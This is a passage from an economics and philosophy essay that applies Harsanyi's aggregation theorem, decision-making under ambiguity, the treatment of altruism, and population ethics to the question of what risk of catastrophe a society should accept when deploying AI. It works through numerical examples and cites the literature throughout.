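Adding up the citizens' maxmin values causes no trouble in this example because deployment gets worse for each of them as δ rises, so 20% is the worst probability for everyone. Society gets a total of 2.400 whether it adds up the individual worst cases or takes the worst case of the total. It can therefore use Harsanyi's weighted sum as its own utility function and apply maxmin to the same range of probabilities as its members. This works even for the translator who would lose from a safe AI, as long as losing a trade is better than dying.

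People also need to be equally cautious. If the boldest citizen judged deployment using a 1% probability of catastrophe and the other two used 20%, the sum would be 0.99 + 0.80 + 0.80 = 2.59, just above the status quo's total. Society would in effect be using the average probability, 13.7%. But for another AI with different stakes, that average would change even if the evidence were the same.

The two methods give different answers when one person's bad scenario is another's good one. Imagine two countries, each with a utility of 0.6. A safe AI would make one of them dominant, with a utility of 1, and leave the other with 0.3. The evidence is compatible with either country having anywhere from a 30% to a 70% chance of winning. Under maxmin, each country assumes it has only a 30% chance, so it values the AI at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 and prefers the status quo. Yet total utility would be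 1.3 whichever country wins, compared with 1.2 now.

A society that adds up the countries' own valuations gets 1.02 and refuses the AI. A society that looks at the total sees no ambiguity, because the countries' opposite fears cancel out, so it accepts the AI even though both countries oppose it. If the AI also brings a known risk of extinction, the second society accepts a risk of up to 1 − 1.2/1.3 = 7.7%, and the first accepts none.

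### Why the sum fails in general

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty*, proved that this conflict extends beyond a single example. They assume that society and its members all maximize expected utility when the odds are known. They also assume a weak form of Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a better result in one state cannot make an option worse, whatever happens in the other state. Finally, the members' tastes must vary enough to satisfy a condition called independent prospects, which means that for each member there are two options without ambiguity between which only that member has a preference.

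Under these conditions, ex ante Pareto again makes society's value for an option a weighted sum of its members' values. But if anyone with a positive weight cares about ambiguity, nobody else can have a positive weight, which makes that person a dictator. The theorem covers maxmin, and it applies even if everyone has exactly the same set of probabilities. In Harsanyi's theorem, by contrast, it was enough for everyone to agree on a single probability for each event.

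The proof depends on hedging. Suppose someone who uses maxmin assigns a value of 0.3 to each of two bets, one that gives a prize of 1 if the first country wins and one that gives the same prize if the second country wins. A fair coin toss between the bets is worth 0.5 to them, because it gives an even chance of the prize whoever wins. Mixing opposite bets removes the ambiguity, which is why people who dislike ambiguity like such mixtures.

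Society may be indifferent between two results without ambiguity, f and g, although one member prefers f and another prefers g. One bet brings f if the first country wins and g if the second does, and another bet does the reverse. Society gets an equally good result whichever country wins, so the two bets are worth as much to it as f and g. If f is worth 1 and g is worth 0 to the member who prefers f, each bet is worth only 0.3 to that member. The two bets together are then worth 0.6, while f and g together are worth 1. The other member loses 0.4 in the same way, so a weighted sum of their values would have to fall, but society's value stays the same. The contradiction disappears only if the loss is zero, which means nobody minds the ambiguity.

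Gajdos and colleagues show that a member who likes ambiguity cannot balance one who dislikes it. When an option matters to only one member, society's attitude to ambiguity must match that member's, so everyone with a positive weight must have the same attitude as society.

The smooth model leads to the same kind of conflict. In a simple version of their example, two people can each have ⅛ for certain, or an event to which both assign a probability of ½ can determine which of them gets ¼ and which gets nothing. Society weights them equally, so it gets a total of ¼ in every case and is indifferent. Both people strictly prefer the certain ⅛ because φ is concave, so society violates ex ante Pareto even if they have the same φ.

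Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, extended the impossibility to nearly all the rules that economists use for ambiguity. The result applies to any rule that respects statewise dominance and agrees with expected utility when the odds are known. If society follows such a rule, satisfies strict Pareto and has members with sufficiently varied tastes, everyone must maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion.

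There are a few exceptions. Gajdos and colleagues show that society can add up its members' values, even if their attitudes to ambiguity differ, when they all have the same preferences under known odds and hence the same cutoff. This is of little use to a society whose cutoffs range from 1.9% to 35%. Society could also give up dominance and keep the sum of its members' own valuations, as in the first of the two-country societies, but it would then refuse some options whose total is higher whatever happens.

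Third, society could rank options by their value to whoever is worst off, which satisfies the version of Pareto that Gajdos and colleagues use. Among the three citizens, the lowest utility in the status quo is 0.65 and the lowest maxmin value of deployment is 0.80, so society deploys. This result is odd because the rule looks cautious but gives control of the decision to the boldest citizen, who is worst off in the status quo on this scale.

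Letting society value the same result differently in different states also fails to remove the impossibility for people who dislike ambiguity. Mongin and Pivato see some reason to allow this, because nobody would care much about the distribution of income if climate change had nearly destroyed life on earth. Allowing it makes aggregation possible for expected-utility maximisers who disagree, but we can then no longer infer a unique probability from society's choices.

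### Following only robust agreement

Most attempts to avoid these results weaken the Pareto principle. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) proposes that society follow its members only if their agreement does not depend on which probability is right. In the paper's terms, a person *unambiguously* prefers one option to another if it has a higher expected utility under every probability the person considers plausible. If the plausible probabilities range from 1 to 20%, the citizen whose cutoff is 35% unambiguously prefers deployment. The other two prefer it at 1% and reject it at 20%, so neither has an unambiguous preference.

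In the two-country case, both countries prefer the status quo under maxmin. Their preference is not unambiguous, because a country with a 70% chance of winning would value the AI at 0.79. Society can therefore choose the AI without violating the weaker principle.

If tastes are varied enough, a society that respects unambiguous agreement must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. It must also use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. Danan and colleagues apply this to European climate policy. If the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming at 10 to 50% and the British government puts it at 40 to 60%, the European Commission should consider only probabilities from 40 to 50%.

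If some of the three citizens consider a risk of 1 to 10% plausible and the others 5 to 20%, society should use the overlap, 5 to 10%. That whole range is below the social cutoff of 13.9%, so society should deploy the AI. But one very confident person can have too much influence. If someone with a positive weight is sure that the risk is exactly 9%, society has to adopt 9%. If the ranges do not overlap, the only way to respect the principle is to give somebody no weight.

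A second principle avoids this by applying only to options on which everybody has the same tastes, meaning that they value the possible results in the same proportions. Society may then use any weighted average of the probabilities its members consider plausible. In the climate example this gives 10 to 60%, and it would still do so if the French estimate narrowed to 10 to 30% and no longer overlapped with the British one. For the citizens with ranges of 1 to 10% and 5 to 20%, it gives 1 to 20%. The second principle always gives society a range to use, but this one includes 13.9%, so it does not settle whether to deploy.

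Even when all three citizens give the same range of probabilities, 1 to 20%, both principles allow society to use the whole range, only 10.5%, or only 20%. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of making the final choice amounts to a degree of caution like Hurwicz's α, which may vary from one policy to another. The society in the table switches from deployment to refusal when α reaches 0.68. The members' preferences restore Harsanyi's sum but don't determine how cautious society should be.

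Overruling people is also harder to justify here than in the duel. Amy and Bob made incompatible factual judgments, whereas the two countries have the same evidence, agree on the facts, and want to avoid a gamble whose odds they do not know. A society that chooses the AI anyway replaces their attitude to ambiguity with its own. Its best defence is that the total will rise whoever wins, which neither country takes into account. This argument will persuade a utilitarian more than it will persuade the losing country.

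Other versions of the Pareto principle differ in whose beliefs count. Hayashi and Lombardi require society to follow an agreement if each person would be better off according to everybody's probabilities, not only their own. The duel fails this test because Bob's expected loss is 14 by Amy's probabilities. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) considers a society that uses maxmin and shows that, under two Pareto conditions of this kind, every probability in its range must be an average of its members' probabilities. If one expert put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 20%, society could then treat their disagreement as ambiguity. If it kept the whole range, it would judge the AI using the 20% figure and reject it.

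However, averaging people's probabilities can miss what they know collectively. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, an AI has one of three designs, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%, and only the second is deadly. One auditor rules out the third design and another rules out the first. Each now puts the risk of catastrophe at about 4%, so any average of the two is also about 4%. Society would deploy the AI, although the auditors' findings together prove that it is deadly. To avoid this, society has to pool the auditors' evidence, not just their probabilities.

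### A planner who distrusts every estimate

A planner may also worry that all the experts have the wrong model. Mudekereza (2025) begins *Robust Social Planning* with experts who make conflicting predictions about AI, including human extinction, and asks how a utilitarian planner should guard against errors in the experts' beliefs. The planner also considers probabilities that no expert gave, but gives them less weight the further they are from the experts' own.

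Under a version of Danan and colleagues' second principle, the planner adopts one person's belief rather than combining several, because a single belief gives the highest welfare of all the sets of beliefs that the principle permits. The planner treats any average of different people's models as a statistical artefact. If one expert's model implies a 1% risk and another's implies 20%, no model implies 10.5%. This is a fair criticism of averaging, but choosing a belief because it gives the highest welfare is worrying in the case of AI. In the deployment gamble, welfare is highest under the lowest probability of catastrophe, so the planner would apparently side with the more optimistic expert. *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, a later version of the paper, keeps the result that society adopts one individual's belief.

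Mudekereza shows that aggregation can be restored if people's tastes differ, some of their beliefs overlap, and each person's set contains all the probability models within a certain distance of their best guess. If the sets overlap at only one point, society has to adopt that point. For example, if one person's range is 1 to 10% and another's is 10 to 20%, society has to use 10%. The shared point lies between the two best guesses, closer to that of the person with the narrower range. This gives more weight to the more confident person, which is reasonable if their confidence reflects better evidence, but not if it reflects a failure to consider how their model might be wrong.

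### A range of cutoffs

Another approach is to drop the completeness axiom, so that people and society can leave some lotteries unranked. People may be unsure how much they value the good outcome even when they know the odds. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) represent such a person by a set of utility functions, and the person prefers one lottery to another only if all the functions agree. Under the Pareto principle, society also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of functions from its members' sets.

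Suppose the three citizens are unsure of their cutoffs, which could be anywhere from 25 to 45% for the first, 3 to 7% for the second, and 1 to 3% for the third. With G = 1 and equal weights, the possible social cutoffs run from (25 + 3 + 1)/3 = 9.7% to (45 + 7 + 3)/3 = 18.3%. A society that keeps all of these cutoffs instead of choosing one prefers deployment if the risk is below 9.7%, prefers the status quo if it is above 18.3%, and has no preference in between. A society that could not choose among the four scales for comparing people could similarly keep the cutoffs from all four, which range from 4.0% to 17.6% for the original three citizens.

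The Pareto principle allows society to pick one utility function for each citizen and settle on 13.9% instead of keeping the whole range, even though the citizens are unsure. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further principle to prevent this. If no member considers one option at least as good as another, society must not either. At a risk of 26%, for instance, the first citizen is undecided and the other two prefer the status quo. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't settle this case, but under the further principle society may not consider deployment at least as good as the status quo, because no citizen does.

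Kurata and Nakamura prove that society must then keep at least one weighted sum for every combination of its members' possible utility functions. If it also keeps the weights equal, it has to accept the whole range from 9.7% to 18.3%. But in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) find that when the probabilities are imprecise, the principle usually makes one person's tastes decisive, even if everyone has the same set of probabilities. They again attribute this to spurious unanimity, and weaken the principle to avoid it.

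A society with no preference still has to either deploy the AI or hold back, so it needs a rule about the burden of proof. If developers must show that deployment is better, the highest plausible risk has to be below 9.7%. If opponents must show that it is worse, the lowest plausible risk has to be above 18.3%. When the evidence is compatible with any risk from 1 to 20%, neither side can meet its burden, so the society holds back under the first rule and deploys under the second.

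## Should people's concern for one another be counted?

Someone who says how much risk of AI catastrophe they would accept is probably thinking of more than their own death. They may also be thinking of their children, their friends, strangers in other countries and the future of humanity. The worked examples have mostly assumed that each person's utility depends only on what happens to that person, but the theorem doesn't require this. Harsanyi writes in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, though they give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. If society adds up utilities that already include other people's welfare, it may count some people's welfare more than once.

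### Counting A twice

In the earlier example, A and B have cutoffs of 35% and 2%, G = 1 for both, and the social cutoff is 18.5% under equal weights. Their self-regarding utilities, a and b, cover only their own lives and are 0.65 and 0.98 in the status quo.

Now suppose that each also cares about the other, at half the weight they give themselves. A's utility becomes a + ½b and B's becomes b + ½a, which add up to 1.5(a + b). This is one and a half times the original sum, so the social cutoff is still 18.5%. The highest risk A would accept falls to 24% and the highest B would accept rises to 13%, so their concern for each other brings their individual cutoffs closer together without changing the average.

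If only B cares about the other person, the sum is 1.5a + b. A counts one and a half times as much as B, and the social cutoff rises to (1.5 × 35% + 2%)/2.5 = 21.8%. If only A cares, the cutoff falls to 15.2%.

In a larger society, a person's effective weight is 1 plus all the concern that other people have for them. Someone with a large and devoted family therefore counts for more than someone who lives alone and has no friends. This unequal weighting changes the social cutoff only if the people who receive the most concern have different cutoffs from everyone else, but it is hard to defend even when the cutoff stays the same. Ronald Dworkin made this objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reports that he called such weighting a form of double counting, because a person's chance of getting what they want then depends on how much others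 like them.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so society can adjust them to correct for people's concern for one another. When only B cares about the other, society can give A's full utility a weight of ½ and B's a weight of 1. The total is then ½a + b + ½a, or a + b, and the cutoff is 18.5% again. But to do this, society has to know how much of B's answer is concern for A.

### Paying for other people's benefits

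Economists face the same problem when they ask what people would pay for something that benefits many people at once. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, imagines that Alice and Bob can rent a larger flat, with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. These benefits add up to $300 and the extra rent is only $250, yet moving would leave both worse off. If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and so loses $25. Each also minds the other's loss half as much as their own, which adds $12.50 and makes each $37.50 worse off in total. The $300 included their pleasure in each other's rooms but left out their regret about each other's rent. Counting only what each would pay for their own room gives $200, which is less than the extra rent and correctly implies that they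 should stay where they are.

Bergstrom calls people purely altruistic if they care about others' welfare as those others see it. In a society of such people, a project whose private benefits exceed its cost can always be paid for in a way that makes everyone better off. A project can also make everyone better off without meeting this condition, for example if a generous person is happy to pay for something that mainly benefits a friend.

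Bergstrom gets a stronger result by assuming that no transfer of money alone would make everyone better off, and that preferences and costs have the usual convex shapes. Under these assumptions, if the private benefits of a small increase in a public good add up to less than the increase costs, no increase of any size can make everyone better off. This is because a small cut in the public good, with the savings shared out, would make everyone better off. If some increase would do so too, a suitable average of the cut and the increase would leave the amount of the public good unchanged and still make everyone better off. Only the distribution of money would have changed, which the first assumption rules out.

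Research that makes AI safer is a public good of this kind, because it lowers the risk for everybody. Bergstrom's result suggests that a government deciding how much to spend on it should ask what people would pay for their own safety and ignore what they would pay for other people's.

This advice is wrong if people care about others' safety but not about their money. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, shows that, within a utilitarian framework, society should count payments for others' safety in full if and only if altruism is exclusively safety-focused. A safety-focused person wants others to be safe and is indifferent to everything else that affects their utility. Suppose a programme protects two people, each of whom values their own protection at $100 and gives half weight to whatever they care about in the other. If each pays t dollars, the most they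 should pay is as follows:

| What each cares about in the other | Net benefit to each | Highest worthwhile payment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole welfare | (100 − t) + ½(100 − t) | $100 |
| Safety only | (100 − t) + ½ × 100 | $150 |
| Money only | (100 − t) − ½t | $67 |

In the first row, each person's concern covers both the other's benefit and the other's payment, so it cancels out. In the second row, neither person minds what the other pays, so nothing offsets the extra $50. At a price of $130, both people want the programme, even though each pays $30 more than their own safety is worth to them. A government that left out their concern for each other would reject it.

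Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the analysis to more degrees and types of concern. Real people may fall between the rows of the table, in which case the right figure for them falls between the corresponding payments. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, points out that ignoring altruism makes the usual figures for the value of life too low if people care more about others' safety than about others' wealth, and too high if they care more about others' wealth.

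### What kind of concern changes the cutoff

The same distinction applies to the deployment gamble. Suppose everyone in a society is like A, with a self-regarding cutoff of 35%. If each person gives half weight to the whole welfare of one other person, S and G both rise by half and everyone's cutoff is still 35%. If each person instead gets an extra 0.5 of utility from the other person being alive, however well off that person is, S becomes 1.15 and G becomes 1.5, so everyone's cutoff falls to 23%. At a risk of 30%, everyone then opposes deployment, but the sum of self-regarding utilities favours it. Leaving out this kind of concern therefore violates ex ante Pareto.

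For the original A and B, the same concern lowers the social cutoff from 18.5% to 12.3%, although each cares equally about the other. The cutoff falls because concern for people's survival increases the loss from a catastrophe but not the gain from a successful AI. In the society of people like A, the cutoff would be 5.8% if everyone had this concern for ten others instead of one.

Society can leave altruism out of the sum without changing the result if people care about others' whole welfare, as those others see it, and everyone receives the same amount of concern. If some people receive more of this concern than others, leaving it out changes the result, and the reason to do so is to give everyone equal weight. Concern for others' safety alone should stay in, at least if society wants to respect what its members unanimously prefer.

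### What people say they would pay

Surveys can help show which kind of concern people have. Andersson and Lindberg (2008), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, report a 1998 survey in the Swedish city of Örebro. They sent questionnaires to 1,950 people, and 55% responded. They asked most people about renting an imaginary device that would remove all risk of death or severe injury in city traffic, about 2 in 10,000 a year. Different groups answered for different beneficiaries, and one group considered a public safety programme with the same effect.

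| Who would be safer | Average payment compared with own safety |
|---|---|
| One of the respondent's children | 2 to 3 times as much |
| The whole household | 1.7 to 1.85 times as much |
| A relative or friend | 33 to 51% as much |
| Everyone in the city | 33 to 57% as much |

In the two groups that answered about relatives and friends, 19% and 24% would pay for a device. To find out what kind of altruism this was, Andersson and Lindberg asked these people whether they would spend the same money on a voucher, which the recipient could use for the device or anything else. A pure altruist should like the voucher at least as much, since it lets the recipient decide. Only 14% and 18% of those willing to buy the device would buy the voucher, which is 2.7% and 4.3% of the two groups. Andersson and Lindberg also describe an experiment by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist, in which 41% of subjects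 were willing to donate nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes, but only about 8% of all subjects would have given the same amount in money.

These results suggest that most people who would pay for others' safety care about safety in particular, which by Jones-Lee's argument is a reason to count their concern. But some of the Örebro survey's results are hard to reconcile. People who care about their relatives' safety should value a programme that protects the whole city more than a device that protects only themselves, yet respondents valued it much less. Andersson and Lindberg suggest that respondents may distrust public provision, enjoy the act of giving, or doubt that others would contribute. Respondents were also willing to pay no more to protect a whole household than a single child, though nearly everyone who answered about a child was a mother, so the groups are not strictly comparable.

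A study by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, found much more concern for the public. Bergstrom reports that people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. The country has more than thirty times as many people as the state, so their concern barely grew with the number of people protected. Multiplying what someone would pay to protect one stranger by eight billion would therefore be a mistake. None of these studies covered extinction, and how a person feels about a friend dying in traffic may be a poor guide to how they feel about a disaster that would kill them both.

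### Which preferences Harsanyi leaves out

Harsanyi's theorem adds up whatever utilities people have, including those that depend on hatred. If B dislikes A enough to give A's welfare a weight of −½, the sum becomes ½a + b and the social cutoff falls from 18.5% to 13%, because B would rather A not benefit from AI. Chang observes that giving hostile preferences less weight does not solve this problem, because a large enough majority can still outweigh its victim. If 200 people each give a neighbour's welfare a weight of −0.01, the neighbour's effective weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and harming the neighbour raises the social total.

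Harsanyi's solution is to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Utilitarian ethics, in his view, rests on goodwill towards other people, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. Someone with hostile feelings still belongs to the moral community, but those feelings don't count towards social utility. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) similarly argues that without such filters, a utilitarian cannot distinguish the utility of food to a starving person from the utility of sadism.

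In 1992 Harsanyi went further, saying in a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that society should leave out all "external preferences", Dworkin's term for preferences about what other people should have. This excludes preferences that come from love as well as those that come from malice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already objected that leaving out such preferences is a kind of undercounting that denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that calling something "double counting" doesn't settle the matter, because counting B's concern for A seems like counting A twice only if we have already decided that B's concern should not count.

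Even if we leave out people's concern for others, we should still count how that concern affects their own lives. Sen distinguishes sympathy, which affects how we feel, from commitment, which can move us to act without making us feel better or worse. A child's death harms the parent as well as the child, so the parent's grief belongs in the parent's self-regarding utility. This matters if an AI kills some people and leaves others to mourn them, but not if it kills everyone.

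### The conflict with the Pareto principle

Excluding people's concern for one another can violate the theorem's Pareto premise. Suppose B is A's parent and gives A's welfare twice as much weight as their own. B's full utility is b + 2a, which is 2.28 in the status quo and 3 in the good outcome, so B would accept a risk of up to 24%. A would still accept up to 35%. At a risk of 20%, both want to deploy the AI, but a society that adds up only their self-regarding utilities has a cutoff of 18.5% and refuses. This conflict does not arise if B gives A less weight than themselves, because B's cutoff is then below 18.5%. But the Örebro parents who would pay two or three times as much for a child's safety as for their own suggest that the stronger kind of concern is common.

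Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, raises a further objection. Utilitarians usually treat all satisfaction as the same kind of thing, whatever its source, which seems to leave them no consistent reason to count some satisfactions and ignore others. Self-regarding and external preferences may also be impossible to separate in practice. Riley reports that Harsanyi admitted this and proposed excluding certain choices because of their content.

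One reply is that Harsanyi's Pareto principle already applies to corrected preferences. He defines social utility by people's "true" preferences, those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. We can go further and apply the principle only to self-regarding preferences. The proof still works if the theorem's premises hold for these preferences. But Harsanyi justified his correction by saying that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for them. Correcting B's mistakes respects that standard, whereas ignoring B's considered love for A is harder to justify this way. Restricting the principle would also require society to do what is in everyone's interests even if everyone wished otherwise.

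Hostile preferences provide a better defence of laundering. Suppose two enemy countries each give the other's welfare a weight of −2. If each has a welfare of 1 when both live in peace and prosperity, each country's full utility is 1 − 2 = −1. Extinction is worth 0, so both prefer it. Few people would think society should follow this unanimous preference, and anyone who thinks it shouldn't has accepted some limit on ex ante Pareto.

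Chang proposes a compromise in which society follows unanimous preferences and launders preferences only when people disagree. In the parent and child case, society would deploy at a risk of 20%, because both want to. At 30% they disagree, so society would use the self-regarding sum and refuse. This respects a parent's love without letting it override anyone who objects, but it would still let the two enemy countries choose extinction. Chang admits that such rules break some conditions theorists often impose. By Harsanyi's theorem, Chang's society would have to violate the vNM axioms if it had enough different options, because no positive weights on a and b + 2a give the equal sum a + b.

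### A wish that humanity continue

Many people would also like humanity to go on after they die, even if nobody they know is affected. Counting this wish is not double counting if the sum covers only people now alive, because the wish is not about their welfare.

Counting such concern can greatly change the social cutoff. If A and B each gain 0.5 from knowing that humanity will continue, in both the status quo and the good outcome, their cutoff falls from 18.5% to 12.3%, just as it did when each cared about the other's survival. But people may also care about what humanity achieves. If humanity's future is worth 0.5 to each of them in the status quo and 1 in the good outcome, perhaps because they hope that AI will help humanity settle other planets, the cutoff rises to 34%.

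Harsanyi would not count the wish for humanity to survive. In the 1992 note he calls desires about the distant future "extraneous", expects sensible people to give them very low priority, and says that society should certainly exclude them along with all other external preferences. His earlier argument against malice doesn't support this, since wanting humanity to survive harms nobody. He also argues in the note that people want real accomplishments and not just pleasant experiences, and that their interests reach "far beyond" their own inner lives. A scientist who has spent forty years on a problem that only later generations can solve has a personal stake in whether those generations exist, so at least that part of the wish seems to belong in self-regarding utility.

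Dworkin's reason for excluding moral and political preferences is more persuasive. A moral theory should itself determine whether human extinction is bad apart from the deaths it involves. If society counts people's opinions on this, the answer depends on how many people hold them and how strongly. Chang compares a utilitarian who counts such opinions to a political pollster. Counting them would also make extinction less bad if a generation were indifferent to it. But if society ignores a universal wish for humanity to survive, it may again deploy an AI that all its members oppose.

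In practice, economists often count such wishes. Bergstrom discusses surveys of "existence value", which ask what people would pay to preserve animals they never expect to see, such as whooping cranes. If a government counts people's wish for whooping cranes to survive, it has no obvious reason to ignore their wish for other people to survive. The survey answers are hard to interpret, however. When Stevens and colleagues went back to people who had offered money for wildlife, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, which is different from saying how much the animals' existence is worth to them. Bergstrom recommends asking people for the largest tax increase they would accept for themselves and others like them, so that they consider everyone's costs as well as the benefit.

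There is therefore a good case for counting the wish if the sum includes only living people. If society also counts future people's welfare directly, much of the wish is concern for people already in the sum, and adding that part would count their welfare twice.

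## Does adding up living people leave out future generations?

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed list of people, and the social cutoffs so far have counted only people alive today. An AI that killed them all would also prevent anyone from being born after them. We can't just add those future people to the list, because the theorem requires each person on it to have a utility in every outcome. Someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no utility in the catastrophe, so society has no preference of theirs to follow. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Karnofsky mentions several possible lists, including the people alive now and everyone who could ever exist, and finds no satisfying way to choose between them.

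### What the theorem needs when the population can change

Suppose society weights everyone equally on a common scale. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a separate formula, a(u₁ + … + uₙ) + b, for each possible population. When the population is fixed, the constant b doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every option. But a choice that could end in extinction compares different populations, each with its own a and b, and the theorem does not determine how one population's constants relate to another's.

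Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed a family of rules that connects them through a critical level c, the utility at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. Assume that c is the same however many other people there are and however well off they are. If the existing people have a total utility of T, and a′ and b′ are the constants for the larger population, then

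a′(T + c) + b′ = aT + b

for every T. This is possible only if a′ = a and b′ = b − ac. Each extra person lowers the constant by ac, so society adds up u − c for everyone who ever exists. In the general version, society first transforms the utilities, for instance by taking square roots, as a prioritarian would.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal population ethics*, derived the same family of rules from the principle that the utilities of the dead should not affect society's choices. In their framework, society also may not discount utility just because it comes later. Their *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles* (1998) extends the rules to lotteries by counting u − c only in the states where a person is alive. Someone who has a 90% chance of existing, and whose life would be worth 1, contributes 0.9 × (1 − c).

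McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, instead treat non-existence as one more condition a person can be in. They start with a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone, where a prospect can include a chance of never existing. They impose one mild condition on this ranking, that adding the same chance of non-existence to two prospects does not change which is better. If the ranking also follows expected utility theory, society must rank lotteries by expected total utility, with non-existence counting as zero. They derive strict Pareto and the vNM axioms for society from weaker premises, whereas Harsanyi assumed both. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches a similar family of rules without assuming expected utility theory, and finds that letting the population vary removes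 the need for one contentious assumption.

So adding up well-being still works when the population can change, but society has to decide how good a life must be for creating it to count as an improvement.

### Three views about creating lives

Total utilitarianism sets c at zero, the utility of a life only just worth living. Every life above zero adds value, so a large enough population of lives slightly above zero is better than ten billion excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

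A positive critical level c avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding a life worth less than c lowers the total. But if c is 0.2, adding ten people with lives worth 0.1 each lowers the total by 1, while adding one person with a miserable life worth −0.5 lowers it by only 0.7. Society should then prefer to create the one miserable person rather than the ten, even though all ten would have lives worth living.

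On a person-affecting view, society should promote the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever it does, and creating more people is neither good nor bad in itself. John Broome raised a well-known difficulty for this idea in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be worth 1, or could move house first and have the same child with a life worth 2. If each option is exactly as good as having no child, the two options must be equally good, yet the second is plainly better for the child.

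Defenders can reply that having the child is incomparable with having no child, rather than equally good. This amounts to using a range of critical levels and withholding judgment when they rank the options differently. McCarthy and colleagues allow for this incomparability, but most work in the field requires every pair of populations to be comparable, according to Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Population ethics with thresholds*.

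### How the future changes the cutoff

Let F_S be the expected value of all future people's lives in the status quo, and F_G their expected value if the AI is safe. After a catastrophe there are no such lives, so the cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 − (ΣaᵢSᵢ + F_S) / (ΣaᵢGᵢ + F_G).

Future generations can be added to the sum as if they were one more member of society, with a stake of F_G and their own cutoff, 1 − F_S/F_G. Including them makes society accept less risk if their cutoff is below that of living people, and more risk if it is above.

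Suppose every living person has S = 0.65 and G = 1, and ten people will be born later for each person now alive. Each of those future lives is worth 1 without the AI and 1.1 with it. The critical level applies only to the future people, because the living exist in every outcome.

| View | F_S per living person | F_G per living person | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | not counted | not counted | 35% |
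| Total (c = 0) | 10 | 11 | 11% |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 19% |
| Critical level of 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 45% |

The total view gives the lowest figure because catastrophe would deprive future people of their whole lives, while a safe AI would improve those lives by only a tenth. A critical level of 0.9 removes most of the value of a future life, which makes the improvement large by comparison and raises the cutoff above the one for living people alone. At a critical level of 1.2, the status quo would be worse than extinction, which is a good reason to reject so high a level. Someone who accepts every critical level from 0 to 0.9 as reasonable would have no settled view about any risk between 11% and 45%.

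An impersonal concern for the future is not always a reason to hold back, because a safe AI could remove other dangers to future lives. If there were a 20% chance that a war or an engineered disease would prevent those ten lives, and a safe AI removed that danger, F_S would fall to 8 under the total view and the cutoff would rise from 11% to 28%.

### Why less discounting can raise Jones's cutoff

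Jones's second model already includes future people, because it adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. A growing population gives the future more weight, so the model subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate. The 1% used earlier is this difference. Jones lowers it to −0.45% to see what happens if society gives the future more weight. The table shows the cutoffs for a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

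| γ | Baseline | Baseline, mortality halved | Less discounting | Less discounting, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, discounting the future less makes society more cautious. Ordinary growth of 2% a year will bring later generations close to the upper bound on utility anyway, so a singularity would add little to their lives, while a catastrophe would prevent them from living at all. For γ = 2, the status quo is worth 1,233 and a singularity 1,273, which gives the 3.1% cutoff. As the effective discount rate, which includes the death rate, approaches zero, the cutoff does too.

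Lower mortality reverses the result because it reduces the effective rate. In the baseline, halving the death rate makes a future at the upper bound worth only a third more. With less discounting, the same change cuts the effective rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes such a future eleven times as valuable, or worth 14,000, and 1 − 1,233/14,000 is 91.2%.

Much of that gain comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He argues that his conclusion does not depend on this, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and society does not discount the future. If AI doubles their lifespans, it eventually doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

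The example still assumes there is room for twice as many people. If limited resources kept the population at its present size, doubling lifespans would halve the number of births. Total utility in each year would stay the same, so a total utilitarian who ignored the transition should accept no risk for the change. A critical level would make some risk acceptable, because it is deducted once per life and there would be fewer lives. With normal lives worth 1 and a critical level of 0.2, the cutoff would be 11%. Jones's 91% therefore depends as much on population growth as on longer lives.

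### Counting only people alive today

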